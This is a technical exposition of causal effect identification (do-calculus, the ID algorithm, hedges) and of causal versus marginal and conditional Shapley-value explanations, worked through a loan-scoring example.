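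Pearl illustrates the front-door formula with smoking, tar deposits in the lungs and cancer, where a hidden gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar, measuring tar is enough to find smoking's effect on cancer without measuring the gene. Statisticians usually warn against adjusting for anything the treatment affects. The front-door formula is an exception, but it needs two stages of adjustment.

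These conditions are hard to meet. People with more money can save more without joining any scheme, which violates the first condition. Measuring the money applicants have left each month after bills would not work either if wealthy parents help with rent, because family wealth would then affect both income and the money left over.

### The three rules of do-calculus

The third step above assumed that we could treat the savings of scheme members to whom we had given a high income as the savings of people we had enrolled ourselves. Pearl's *do-calculus* is a set of three rules for checking such substitutions against the graph.

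The graph $G_{\overline{X}}$ is $G$ without the arrows into $X$, including double-headed ones, and $G_{\underline{X}}$ is $G$ without the arrows out of $X$. The symbol $\perp$ means that the variables after the bar block every path between the two sets.

- **Rule 1** lets us add or drop an observation that is irrelevant after the intervention:

$$P(y \mid do(x), z, w) = P(y \mid do(x), w) \quad \text{if } (Y \perp Z \mid X, W) \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}}.$$

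- **Rule 2** lets us swap an intervention for an observation when no unblocked back-door path connects $Z$ to $Y$:

$$P(y \mid do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \mid do(x), z, w) \quad \text{if } (Y \perp Z \mid X, W) \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}\,\underline{Z}}.$$

- **Rule 3** lets us add or drop an intervention that does not affect $Y$:

$$P(y \mid do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \mid do(x), w) \quad \text{if } (Y \perp Z \mid X, W) \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}\,\overline{Z(W)}}.$$

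Here $Z(W)$ is the set of variables in $Z$ that are not ancestors of any variable in $W$ in the graph $G_{\overline{X}}$. If $W$ is empty, $Z(W)$ is all of $Z$. The restriction matters because observing an effect of $Z$ can make $Z$ informative about the effect's other causes.

An effect is identifiable if these rules and ordinary probability can turn it into an expression without any $do$. For the savings scheme, ordinary probability gives

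$$P(s \mid do(i)) = \sum_e P(e \mid do(i))\,P(s \mid e, do(i)).$$

Rule 2 turns $P(e \mid do(i))$ into $P(e \mid i)$, since the only back-door path, $I \leftrightarrow S \leftarrow E$, has two arrowheads meeting at $S$. The other term takes two moves:

$$P(s \mid e, do(i)) = P(s \mid do(e), do(i)) = P(s \mid do(e)).$$

The first equality is Rule 2. Deleting the arrows into $I$ and out of $E$ leaves only $I \to E$, so nothing connects $E$ to $S$. The second is Rule 3, because deleting the arrows into $I$ and $E$ leaves only $E \to S$, and nothing connects $I$ to $S$. What remains is the effect of membership:

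$$P(s \mid do(e)) = \sum_{i'} P(s \mid i', do(e))\,P(i' \mid do(e)) = \sum_{i'} P(s \mid i', e)\,P(i').$$

Rule 2 removes the first $do$ in the sum and Rule 3 the second. Putting the pieces together gives the front-door formula.

In the bow graph, neither rule applies. Rule 2 requires $I$ and $S$ to be independent once we delete $I \to S$, but $I \leftrightarrow S$ still connects them. Rule 3 requires them to be independent once we delete $I \leftrightarrow S$, but $I \to S$ remains. We know from the two models that no formula exists here. In general, though, failing to find a derivation might only mean that the three rules are too few, and in 1995 Pearl left open whether they were enough.

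### Double-headed paths from a variable to its children

Tian and Pearl found a test that requires no search for a derivation. The effect of a single variable $X$ on all the other variables together is identifiable if and only if no path of double-headed arrows connects $X$ to any of its children. In other words, none of the variables that $X$ directly affects may be in its confounded component. If $Q_X$ is the factor for that component and $v'$ stands for the values of all the other variables, the effect is

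$$P(v' \mid do(x)) = \frac{P(v)}{Q_X} \sum_x Q_X.$$

The reason lies in where the value $x$ appears in $Q_X$. If no child of $X$ is in the component, $x$ appears only in the term that generates $X$. Summing over $x$ makes that term equal 1, which removes it, as an intervention would. If a child is in the component, $x$ also appears in the child's term, so the sum would average over the child's responses to every value of $X$ instead of giving its response to the value we imposed.

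With the savings scheme, income's only child is membership, which has no double-headed arrows. The factor for $\{I, S\}$ is $P(i)\,P(s \mid i, e)$. Summing this factor over income and multiplying by the remaining factor, $P(e \mid i)$, gives the front-door formula. Without the scheme, the test fails because savings are both a child of income and in income's component.

In a less obvious example, which Pearl takes from the statistician William Cochran, farmers fumigate their soil ($X$) to kill eelworms and so increase their oat yield ($Y$). They decide which plots to treat based on last year's eelworm population, which nobody has measured. Laboratory tests give the eelworm population before treatment ($Z_1$), after treatment ($Z_2$) and at the end of the season ($Z_3$). Last year's population affects $Z_1$, and it affects $Z_3$ through the number of birds, which is also unmeasured. The fumigant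 directly affects only $Z_2$ and the yield.

The hidden causes put $X$, $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ into one confounded component. Neither child of $X$ belongs to it, so the effect of fumigation is identifiable even though the farmers' choices depend on an unrecorded factor. If another hidden cause, such as drainage, affected both $Z_3$ and the yield, the path $X \leftrightarrow Z_3 \leftrightarrow Y$ would connect the treatment to one of its children, and the effect would no longer be identifiable. If a hidden cause instead affected $Z_2$ and the yield, the effect would still be identifiable, because neither variable would be connected to $X$ through hidden causes.

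If we care about only some of the outcomes, we can discard every variable that is not an ancestor of those outcomes and apply the same test to what remains. Passing the test is then sufficient for the effect to be identifiable, but Tian and Pearl note that it isn't necessary.

### The ID algorithm

A procedure that settles every case came four years later, from Shpitser and Pearl (2006), in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*. Do-calculus does not tell us in what order to apply its rules, as *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) points out, and the *ID algorithm* solves that problem. It takes a graph and an effect $P(y \mid do(x))$, and returns either a formula or a failure. In the modern version that Shpitser presents, it works like this:

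1. Keep the outcome and every variable with a directed path to it that avoids the variables we intervene on. Ignore the rest for now.
2. Split the variables we kept into confounded components, using only the arrows among them. The effect is a product of one term per component, summed over the variables we kept other than the outcome. Each term is the distribution of that component when somebody sets all the other variables.
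3. For each component, try to derive its term from the observed distribution by *fixing* the variables outside it one at a time. We may fix a variable if none of its descendants is in its confounded component. To do so, we divide the current distribution by the probability of that variable given its non-descendants, and then delete the arrows into it.
4. If this succeeds for every component, multiply the terms and do the sum. If it gets stuck on any of them, report failure.

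Fixing a variable only deletes arrows, so it never prevents us from fixing another one later. The algorithm therefore never has to backtrack, and its running time grows polynomially with the size of the graph.

The extra machinery can help when a graph fails Tian and Pearl's test. Suppose we want the effect of $X$ on $Y$ in a graph whose ordinary arrows form the chain $C \to Z \to X \to Y$, with double-headed arrows $C \leftrightarrow X$ and $C \leftrightarrow Y$. Adjusting for $C$, for $Z$ or for both leaves some back-door path open, and there is no variable between $X$ and $Y$ to use for front-door adjustment.

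The algorithm keeps only $Y$, because every directed path from $C$ or $Z$ to $Y$ goes through $X$. It then has to fix the other three variables. It can't begin with $X$, since $X \leftrightarrow C \leftrightarrow Y$ connects $X$ to its own descendant, nor with $C$, for a similar reason. But $Z$ has no double-headed arrows. Fixing it gives

$$P(c, x, y \mid do(z)) = P(c)\,P(x, y \mid c, z)$$

and deletes the arrow $C \to Z$. Now $C$ has no descendants, so we can fix it, which amounts to summing it out. That breaks the double-headed path from $X$ to $Y$ and allows us to fix $X$ as well:

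$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \frac{\sum_c P(x, y \mid c, z)\,P(c)}{\sum_c P(x \mid c, z)\,P(c)}.$$

The left-hand side does not contain $z$, so the ratio must be the same for every value of $z$. This is a Verma constraint, and an analyst with enough data can use it as a partial check on the graph.

### Hedges

When the algorithm fails, the graph contains a structure called a *hedge*. In Shpitser's formulation, a hedge is a pair of sets of variables, $F$ inside a larger set $F'$, with the following properties:

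- Paths of double-headed arrows connect all the members of $F$ to one another within $F$, and likewise for $F'$.
- $F$ contains none of the variables we intervene on, and $F'$ contains at least one.
- The two sets have the same roots. That is, directed paths within each set lead from all its members to a common group of variables $R$ inside $F$.
- Directed paths lead from $R$ to the outcome without passing through the variables we intervene on. (A root may also be the outcome itself.)

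The bow is the smallest case. For the effect of income on savings, $F$ is $\{S\}$, $F'$ is $\{I, S\}$, and $S$ is the root. The algorithm needs to fix income to compute this effect, but it can't, because savings are a descendant of income and in the same component.

Some hedges contain no bow. In an example from Pearl, $X$ affects $Z_1$, and both $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ affect $Y$. One hidden cause affects both $X$ and $Z_2$, and another affects both $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. We can compute the effect of $X$ on $Z_1$ and on $Z_2$ separately, but not on their joint distribution, so we can't compute its effect on $Y$.

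Two small models prove it. Let the hidden causes be fair coins, $U_1$ shared by $X$ and $Z_2$, and $U_2$ shared by $Z_2$ and $Z_1$. Write $a \oplus b$ for the function that is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose first that

$$X = U_1, \quad Z_2 = U_1 \oplus U_2, \quad Z_1 = X \oplus U_2.$$

An observer would see $X$ and $Z_2$ behave like independent coins and $Z_1$ always equal $Z_2$. Now suppose instead that $X = U_1$ and that $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ both simply copy $U_2$. An observer would see exactly the same thing. But if somebody sets $X$ from outside, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ go on agreeing in the copying model, while in the other model they agree only half the time. If $Y$ depends on whether they agree, the two models disagree about the effect of $X$ on $Y$. (To make every combination of values possible, we can add the same small chance of error to $Z_1$ and $Y$ in both models.)

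### Completeness

Shpitser and Pearl proved that the ID algorithm is *complete*, meaning that whenever it fails, the effect is not identifiable. They also proved that do-calculus is complete, which answered the question from 1995. Huang and Valtorta (2012) independently reached the same conclusion in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, first presented in 2006. They showed that the rules of do-calculus justify each step of an algorithm of their own that they had already proved complete. They also found that Rule 1 is redundant, since applying Rule 2 and then Rule 3 has the same result.

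The rules are complete, so if no sequence of them removes the $do$ from an expression, then two models like the earnings and wealth models must exist, and no formula can compute the effect from the data. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) extends the result to effects within a subgroup, $P(y \mid do(x), z)$.

Shpitser and Pearl's 2006 paper included an incorrect corollary, which stated that an effect is identifiable only if there is no hedge for it or for any effect that involves fewer of the same interventions and outcomes. Shpitser gives a counterexample in which the effect of setting two variables is identifiable but the effect of setting just one of them is not. The loan graph is another counterexample. There is a hedge for the effect of income on the score, but setting both income and savings determines the score completely, because the lender's formula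 has no other inputs. The algorithm itself needs no correction, and it fails if and only if there is a hedge for the effect in question.

In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) confirm that do-calculus is complete for the classical problem, where one data set covers all the measured variables, but show that it is incomplete for arbitrary collections of partial data sets. In their example, a hidden cause links $X$ and $Z$, $X$ affects $W$, and $Z$ affects $T$. Three data sets cover $X$ with $Z$, $X$ with $T$, and $Z$ with $W$. Together they determine the joint distribution of $W$ and $T$, but computing it requires solving a system of linear equations that may have many solutions, all of which give the same distribution. Do-calculus can only produce formulas that add, subtract, multiply and divide the given probabilities, and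 Kivva and colleagues prove that no single such formula works in every model. The lender has all its variables in one data set, so the classical result applies to it.

### Experiments, new measurements and stronger assumptions

When an effect can't be computed from the records, the most direct way to get it is to run an experiment. Randomising income would stop family wealth from affecting it, which removes $I \leftrightarrow S$ from the graph. When that is impractical, it may be enough to randomise something else. Pearl gives the example of cholesterol and heart disease, where it is easier to control people's diets than the cholesterol in their blood. Randomising diet is enough if diet affects the heart only through cholesterol and the effect of cholesterol is identifiable once diet is randomised. The second condition fails if a hidden cause affects both cholesterol and heart disease, unless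 we can also measure a variable through which cholesterol affects the disease.

*Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification* (2022) proves that finding the lowest-cost set of interventions that makes an effect identifiable is at least as hard as weighted vertex cover, the problem of choosing points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them and their total weight is as low as possible. The proof uses a graph with one hedge for each link. No known algorithm solves all large cases of vertex cover quickly.

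Measuring more variables for each applicant can also help, but adding applicants to the data cannot. Väänänen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should We Measure Next?*, ask which single arrow in a graph an analyst should investigate. Investigating a double-headed arrow means measuring the common causes behind it, and investigating an ordinary arrow means measuring what lies between its two ends. In the bow graph, either investigation makes the effect computable, the first by back-door adjustment and the second by front-door adjustment, provided that the new measurements capture the whole connection and share no hidden causes with anything else. But if $X$ has two children that both affect the outcome, and a separate double-headed arrow joins $X$ to each, no single investigation is enough. Simple graphical tests fully settled 87.7% to 100% of the non-identifiable cases that Väänänen and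 colleagues tried, depending on the type of graph. The paper also gives a slower algorithm that finds every useful arrow.

The results so far hold whatever form the equations take, so the remaining option is to assume more about that form. Suppose that $Y = bX + U$, where $U$ is hidden and may be correlated with $X$. Linearity alone does not identify $b$, but it does if we also have an *instrument*. This is a variable $Z$ that is correlated with $X$, is unrelated to $U$ and affects $Y$ only through $X$. Then $b$ is the covariance of $Z$ and $Y$ divided by the covariance of $Z$ and $X$.

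Suppose a government lottery hands out wage subsidies, and winning raises the share of people with high income by 20 percentage points and the share with high savings by 6. If income has the same effect on everyone's chance of high savings, that effect must be $6/20$, or 30 percentage points. This is correct under the earlier figures for family wealth, in which high income adds 0.3 to the chance of high savings whether or not the family is wealthy. If income affected some people's savings more than others', the ratio could depend on whose income the lottery changed.

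Without an assumption of this kind, an instrument can narrow the range of possible effects but generally does not identify the effect. Pearl gives the example of clinical trials in which a coin flip assigns the treatment but some patients don't take it. Hidden factors may still influence both who complies and who recovers, so the bow between taking the drug and recovery remains. In models that leave the form of the equations open, adding an arrow to a graph can never make an effect identifiable, whereas in a linear model the arrow from an instrument can. *Identification in Tree-shaped Linear Structural Causal Models*, by van der Zander, Wienöbst and colleagues, shows that when the ordinary arrows in a linear model form a tree, the absence of certain double-headed arrows can identify effects even without a classical instrument.

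## If the model can be queried freely, why would hidden causes matter to its explanation?

The lender can't compute the effect of income on savings from its records, but it does own the scoring model. It can enter any income and savings it likes and read off the score. Whether hidden causes still get in its way depends on which of three things it wants to explain about applicant A:

- how the model responds to its inputs, as when a clerk edits the income field on A's form;
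- how the model responds to changes in the world, as when A's actual income falls and savings may fall with it;
- the outcome that the model is supposed to predict, which is whether A repays.

### Editing the form

SHAP, the best-known software for computing Shapley values of predictions, comes from a 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee. They defined the value function as a conditional expectation, meaning the average score among people who share the applicant's values for the fixed features $T$:

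$$v_{\text{cond}}(T) = E[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T].$$

This is hard to compute with many features, so they approximated it by treating the features as independent. The approximation fixes the features in $T$ and draws the others, written $\bar{T}$, from the whole population:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(T) = E[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}})].$$

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this "approximation" is the right definition. They distinguish the real-world feature, such as A's income, from the model input, which is the number on A's form. Normally the feature determines the input, and the inputs determine the score. Intervening on an input cuts its arrow from the real-world feature and leaves every other input unchanged. The expected score after the intervention is therefore $v_{\text{marg}}(T)$, and the only causal fact we need is that the inputs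 cause the output. Hidden causes may well have produced the correlations among the inputs, but they don't affect how the program scores an edited form.

To compute $v_{\text{marg}}(\{I\})$, the lender can take all its past applications, overwrite the income field with "high", leave the savings field alone and run the model again. Half the applications have high savings, so the average score is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.60$. Overwriting savings instead gives 0.80. Putting these two scores into the two-feature formula for A gives 0.10 for income and 0.30 for savings. Because the model is linear, each value can also be computed directly as the feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is $0.2 \times 0.5$ for income and $0.6 \times 0.5$ for savings.

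Conditional values are different. Applicants with high income score 0.78 on average and those with high savings score 0.86, so A gets 0.16 for income and 0.24 for savings. Income gets more credit here because it is evidence of high savings.

Janzing and colleagues think this kind of credit is a mistake and give a simple example. A model has two binary inputs that are always equal, and it returns the first. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Conditional Shapley values divide the 0.5 equally between the two inputs, even though the second has no effect on the output. Marginal values assign all of it to the first.

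They also ran simulations with linear models, taking the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. For a linear model, this is the marginal value by definition. Marginal values came closer to it than conditional ones, both on artificial data and on measurements from smartphone sensors. Because of how the correct attribution was defined, this result doesn't show which kind of value is preferable, though the simulations do illustrate how far apart the two can be.

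Marginal values have their own weakness, because they depend on how the model behaves on strange inputs. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) point out in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that mixing one person's features with another's in census data can produce a husband who has never married. We can still run the model on this input, but no such person appeared in its training data, so its output may be more or less arbitrary, and that output still affects the attributions.

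Researchers can also intervene on a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study medical models that read both images and text, and in which a misleading sentence can override a correct reading of the image. They store the activations from a run without the misleading sentence and paste them, one layer at a time, into a run with it, to see at which layers this restores the correct answer. They argue that the pasted activations no longer depend on unobserved factors, such as ambiguity in the image, that could affect both the activations and the answer. They add that they are not making a claim about how the inputs came about. It is harder to establish what an activation represents. One test, used in the benchmark *MIB* (2025), transplants part of a network's activations from one input to another and checks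 whether the output changes as a hypothesised algorithm implies. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) warns that success on this kind of test is weaker evidence under some ways of matching activations to the algorithm's variables.

### Changing the applicant's circumstances

An applicant who asks why they got a high score may not be asking about the form. If A had earned less, A might also have saved less. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use a value function that takes this into account:

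$$v(T) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \sum_{x_{\bar{T}}} f(x_T, x_{\bar{T}})\,P(x_{\bar{T}} \mid do(x_T)).$$

Here the intervention is on the real-world features. The lender can get $f$ by running the model, but no number of queries will reveal $P(x_{\bar{T}} \mid do(x_T))$, which describes how people's other features change when somebody changes those in $T$. Heskes and colleagues call the resulting attributions *causal Shapley values*. Jung and colleagues later extended them to outcomes that no accessible model computes, and called the extended version *do-Shapley values*.

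The earnings model and the wealth model therefore give different do-Shapley values, even though they fit the lender's records equally well. In the table, the row with no hidden cause uses the earnings model and the last row uses the wealth model. Setting savings does not change income in either model.

| Value function | $v(\{I\})$ | $v(\{S\})$ | Income's share | Savings' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
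| Marginal | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| do-Shapley, no hidden cause | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| do-Shapley, all dependence hidden | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The applicant, the formula and the records are the same in all four rows. Income and savings should get about equal credit for A's score if there is no hidden cause, but savings should get three times as much as income if hidden causes produce all of the dependence. Hidden causes therefore matter to the explanation even though the lender knows its own model perfectly.

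Jung and colleagues note that marginal values equal do-Shapley values when the features do not affect one another, which is why the first and last rows agree. Anyone who uses marginal values to explain how a score responds to real changes in people's lives therefore assumes, perhaps without noticing, that a higher income never leads to higher savings.

Heskes and colleagues use data on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., to show what marginal values leave out. They trained a model to predict daily rentals from the season, the weather and the long-term trend, then compared two days in 2012 when the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the day in October and 6,241 for the day in December. Marginal values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, by temperature. But 13 degrees is cold for October and warm for December. The do-Shapley values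 attributed part of the predictions to the season, so the two days got different explanations.

Heskes and colleagues argue that this is closer to how people explain things, since psychologists have found that we compare an event with what would have been normal in its context. Their claim seems plausible, but they did not test it on users and say that such studies are still needed.

Researchers have not settled on one value function. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, describes the conditional version as standard. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution,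 and they ask researchers to report the assumptions behind it. The names are also confusing. Many papers call marginal values "interventional" because they describe interventions on inputs, so Heskes and colleagues chose the word "causal" to avoid a clash.

### Hidden cause or mutual influence?

To compute do-Shapley values, we need to know how the features affect one another. Heskes and colleagues doubt that many users could draw a complete causal graph, and they note that even a complete graph may leave some effects impossible to compute. They ask for less:

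1. The user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. Features that the user can't put in order go into the same group.
2. For each group with more than one feature, the user chooses an explanation for the dependence that earlier groups don't account for. Either a hidden common cause produces it, or the features influence one another.

The result is a *chain graph*, with arrows between groups and undirected links within them. If $\tau$ stands for a group and $pa(\tau)$ for the features in the groups that affect it, the distribution after an intervention is

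$$P(x_{\bar{T}} \mid do(x_T)) = \prod_{\tau \text{ hidden cause}} P(x_{\tau \cap \bar{T}} \mid x_{pa(\tau)}) \times \prod_{\tau \text{ mutual}} P(x_{\tau \cap \bar{T}} \mid x_{pa(\tau)}, x_{\tau \cap T}).$$

The two products differ only in the last term, $x_{\tau \cap T}$, which stands for the fixed features in the same group. Fixing a feature changes the rest of its group if the features influence one another, but not if they only share a hidden cause.

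Suppose the lender puts income and savings in one group. Choosing "hidden cause" gives the marginal values, 0.10 and 0.30, while choosing "mutual influence" gives the conditional values, 0.16 and 0.24. Heskes and colleagues prove that this correspondence holds for any number of features in a single group. Conditional values therefore have a causal interpretation, but it requires every feature to influence every other. This might be reasonable for obesity and sleep apnoea, which can each make the other worse. It is much less plausible for income and savings, because savings would have to earn a lot of interest to affect income much.

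If the lender instead puts income in an earlier group than savings, it gets 0.19 for income and 0.21 for savings. This ordering assumes that no hidden cause affects both groups. None of the three options fits the graph with both $I \to S$ and $I \leftrightarrow S$. With the earlier figures for family wealth, $v(\{I\})$ is 0.69, and the correct values are 0.145 for income and 0.255 for savings.

The method's formula contains only observed probabilities, so it produces a number for every chain graph. This is possible only because chain graphs can't represent the combinations of causes that would make the number impossible to compute. The software package *shapr* (2025) implements the method and requires users to specify the order of the groups and which groups have hidden common causes. Users who suspect that a hidden cause affects features in two different groups can't enter it.

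### Credit for features that the model ignores

The ignored-input example seems to count against do-Shapley values as well. Suppose the lender stops using income and scores applicants by $0.2 + 0.6\,S$. Applicant A now scores 0.8, which is 0.3 above average. Marginal values attribute all of the 0.3 to savings. But if income affects savings and the two have no hidden common cause, the do-Shapley values are 0.09 for income and 0.21 for savings, even though the lender's formula no longer includes income.

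Conditional values also give income 0.09, whatever the causes are. In the wealth model, a pay rise would change neither A's savings nor A's score, so this credit is wrong as a causal claim. The do-Shapley value of income in that model is zero. It would be above zero only if income affected something the model uses.

When that happens, the credit is defensible, because a high income raised A's chance of having high savings, and the savings raised the score. Heskes and colleagues split each attribution into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the expected score when we fix a feature but leave the distribution of the features not yet fixed as it was. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution changes in response. Under the lender's original formula, income's 0.19 is 0.10 direct and 0.09 indirect. Under the new formula, the direct part is zero and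 the indirect part is still 0.09.

An auditor who wants to know whether the formula uses income should look at the direct part, which is zero for any feature the formula ignores, whatever the causal graph. Someone who wants to know why high earners get better scores needs the indirect part too. The objection does show that the total of 0.19 is easy to misread without this breakdown. The lender can also check that there is no direct effect by running its model, but it can't check the 0.09 that way.

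### Restricting the order

Frye and colleagues compute causal attributions differently. Their *asymmetric Shapley values* average over only some orders of the features, typically those in which known causes come before their effects, rather than over every order. The attributions still add up to the right total, but two features that are equally informative about the prediction no longer have to get equal credit.

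If income comes before savings, only one order is left. With conditional expectations, which Frye and colleagues use, fixing A's income raises the expected score from 0.50 to 0.78, and then fixing savings raises it to 0.90, so income gets 0.28 and savings 0.12. Frye and colleagues also allow the reverse order, which favours immediate causes over root causes and gives income 0.04 and savings 0.36. With marginal expectations, the order would make no difference for this model, because each feature adds the same amount whenever we fix it. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) reports the same agreement in its small examples.

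Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They ordered age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which included education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts several of the later features.

Whether we can call this an effect of sex on the prediction depends on hidden causes. Asymmetric values rely on conditional expectations, so they are correct as causal claims only if no hidden cause connects the earlier features to the later ones. In the loan example with family wealth, income gets a value of 0.28, but its actual effect on the average score, starting from 0.50, is 0.19. If the user can't put two features in order, the method uses both orders and gives the ordinary conditional values, even when only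 a hidden cause connects the features.

Heskes and colleagues found another problem with asymmetric values, which can jump when we add an arrow that has no effect. Take a model that outputs 1 if two independent fair coins differ and 0 if they match. When the output is 1, each coin gets 0.25. If we add an arrow of zero strength from the first coin to the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 0.5, while the do-Shapley values stay the same. Heskes and colleagues still think asymmetric values may be preferable when the causes have a clear order in time, since people tend to give most of the credit to the event that started a chain.

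### When can a double-headed arrow reach the prediction?

In the loan graph, as in that of any deterministic model whose inputs are all in the graph, no double-headed arrow touches $\hat{Y}$. Latent projection adds $X \leftrightarrow \hat{Y}$ only if a path through hidden variables connects the two. No such path exists because every arrow into $\hat{Y}$ comes from an observed input.

This changes if the graph omits an input. Suppose a regulator has the applicants' savings and scores but not their incomes, and can't run the model. Income is then hidden from the regulator, although the lender has it on file. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) gives rules for projecting out one variable at a time, and two of them apply here. Each of the paths $S \leftarrow I \to \hat{Y}$ and $S \leftrightarrow I \to \hat{Y}$ produces a double-headed arrow between $S$ and $\hat{Y}$.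 The first path alone is enough, so the arrow would appear even if family wealth influenced nothing.

The regulator's graph therefore has both $S \to \hat{Y}$ and $S \leftrightarrow \hat{Y}$, which together form a bow. The lender can adjust for income, but the regulator sees only the raw gap of 0.72 and can't tell how much of it is due to savings.

Explanations of image classifiers usually involve an omission like this. The inputs are pixels, but a useful explanation mentions things like fluid in the lung. Sani and colleagues leave the pixels out of the graph and include only labelled features. Unlabelled properties of the image, such as the lighting or overall quality, can also influence the classifier. If one of these shares a cause with a labelled feature, the graph needs a double-headed arrow between that feature and the prediction.

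### Explaining the outcome itself

People often use explanations of a model to decide what to do about the outcome it predicts. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, warns against this. It simulates 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trains a model to predict who will renew. The model has eight inputs, including the customer's discount, the number of bugs they reported and the money spent on advertising to them. Two other variables, how much the customer needs the product and how many bugs they ran into, are hidden from it.

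SHAP shows that the model predicts more renewals among customers who report more bugs, and fewer among those with larger discounts. Both findings describe the model correctly, but they would be bad advice for the company. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into one makes renewal less likely. Customers who need the product tend to renew and to report more of the bugs they find. Discounts have a small positive effect, but the sales staff give the largest ones to customers who seem uninterested.

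The company wants to know the effect of the discount, but product need, the hidden cause, has a much larger effect on renewal. In the simulation's code, raising the discount from zero to 50%, the maximum, adds 0.175 to the log-odds of renewal, while raising product need by one standard deviation directly adds about 1.26.

If the graph contains actual renewal instead of predicted renewal, the discount has both an ordinary arrow and a double-headed arrow to the outcome. The argument that ruled out double-headed arrows to $\hat{Y}$ does not apply here, because product need affects renewal without passing through any of the model's inputs. Unlimited queries to the model cannot remove this confounding, since the model learned only the correlations in the records.

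Measured common causes are easier to deal with. Advertising has no effect on renewal in the simulation, but the model assigns it importance because it is correlated with heavy product use and recent upgrades. Dillon and colleagues correct this with *double machine learning*. They train one model to predict advertising from the other features and another to predict renewal from those features, then check whether the two models' prediction errors are related. They correctly found no evidence that advertising has an effect. For discounts, the same method wrongly gave a large negative effect because it can't adjust for product need, which isn't measured. *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) reports that adjusting for several confounders in this way gave the correct sign for an effect in real sales data. The retention example shows why the method may not succeed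 on data that lack an important confounder.

Even without hidden causes, it is not always clear what an attribution for a real outcome should measure. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who tests for diabetes by measuring blood glucose in a patient who has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. In the example, glucose averages 85 plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. After a breakfast of 100 units, a healthy patient would average 125, so a reading of 125 is unremarkable. After a breakfast of 60 units, a healthy patient would average 109, so the same reading is more suspicious.

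Conditional Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, which a careless reader could mistake for a protective effect. The do-Shapley values are zero for both features, because neither breakfast nor glucose causes diabetes in this example. That is the right answer for someone who wants to prevent diabetes, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know which measurements are informative. Martin and Haufe propose a compromise that observes the feature of interest and intervenes on the others. It assigns zero to breakfast, which then affects only how we interpret the glucose reading. Their method assumes no hidden common causes, so it would not solve the company's problem with discounts.

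## When do the data determine causal feature attributions despite hidden common causes?

The lender's records fit both the earnings model, in which income gets 0.19 of the credit for A's score, and the wealth model, in which it gets 0.10, so the records don't determine income's attribution. In some other graphs, the observed distribution determines every do-Shapley value even though some features share unmeasured causes, and there are quick ways to check whether a graph is one of these.

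### The axioms behind do-Shapley values

For an individual whose $n$ features have the values $x$, the do-Shapley value of feature $j$ is its Shapley value under the value function $v(T) = E[Y \mid do(x_T)]$. The outcome $Y$ may be a model's prediction or a real-world event such as repayment.

Jung and colleagues justify this choice with four axioms. They measure the outcome from its average, so that $E[Y] = 0$.

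- *Perfect assignment*: the attributions add up to $E[Y \mid do(x)]$, the expected outcome when we set every feature.
- *Causal irrelevance*: a feature gets zero if setting it never changes the distribution of $Y$, whichever other features we also set.
- *Causal symmetry*: two features get equal credit if setting one always has the same effect on $Y$ as setting the other, whichever of the remaining features we also set.
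- *Causal approximation*: for any set $T$, the attributions of its members add up to roughly $E[Y \mid do(x_T)]$. More exactly, the attributions minimise a weighted sum of the squared errors over all sets, for some positive and bounded weights.

Do-Shapley values are provably the only attributions that satisfy all four axioms: approximation, irrelevance, symmetry and perfect assignment. The approximation axiom makes each attribution a linear function of the values $v(T)$, because least-squares solutions are linear. Irrelevance then makes the coefficients pair up, so the attribution to feature $j$ is a weighted sum of the differences $v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)$. By symmetry, the weight of each difference can depend only on the size of $T$, and perfect assignment fixes these weights at the Shapley weights.

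The theorem shows that only one attribution method is possible for anyone who wants to summarise the effects of interventions with one number per feature and accepts these axioms. It is a weaker argument for intervening than it may seem, because every axiom is already about what happens when we set features. Someone who prefers conditional expectations could write parallel axioms about observing features.

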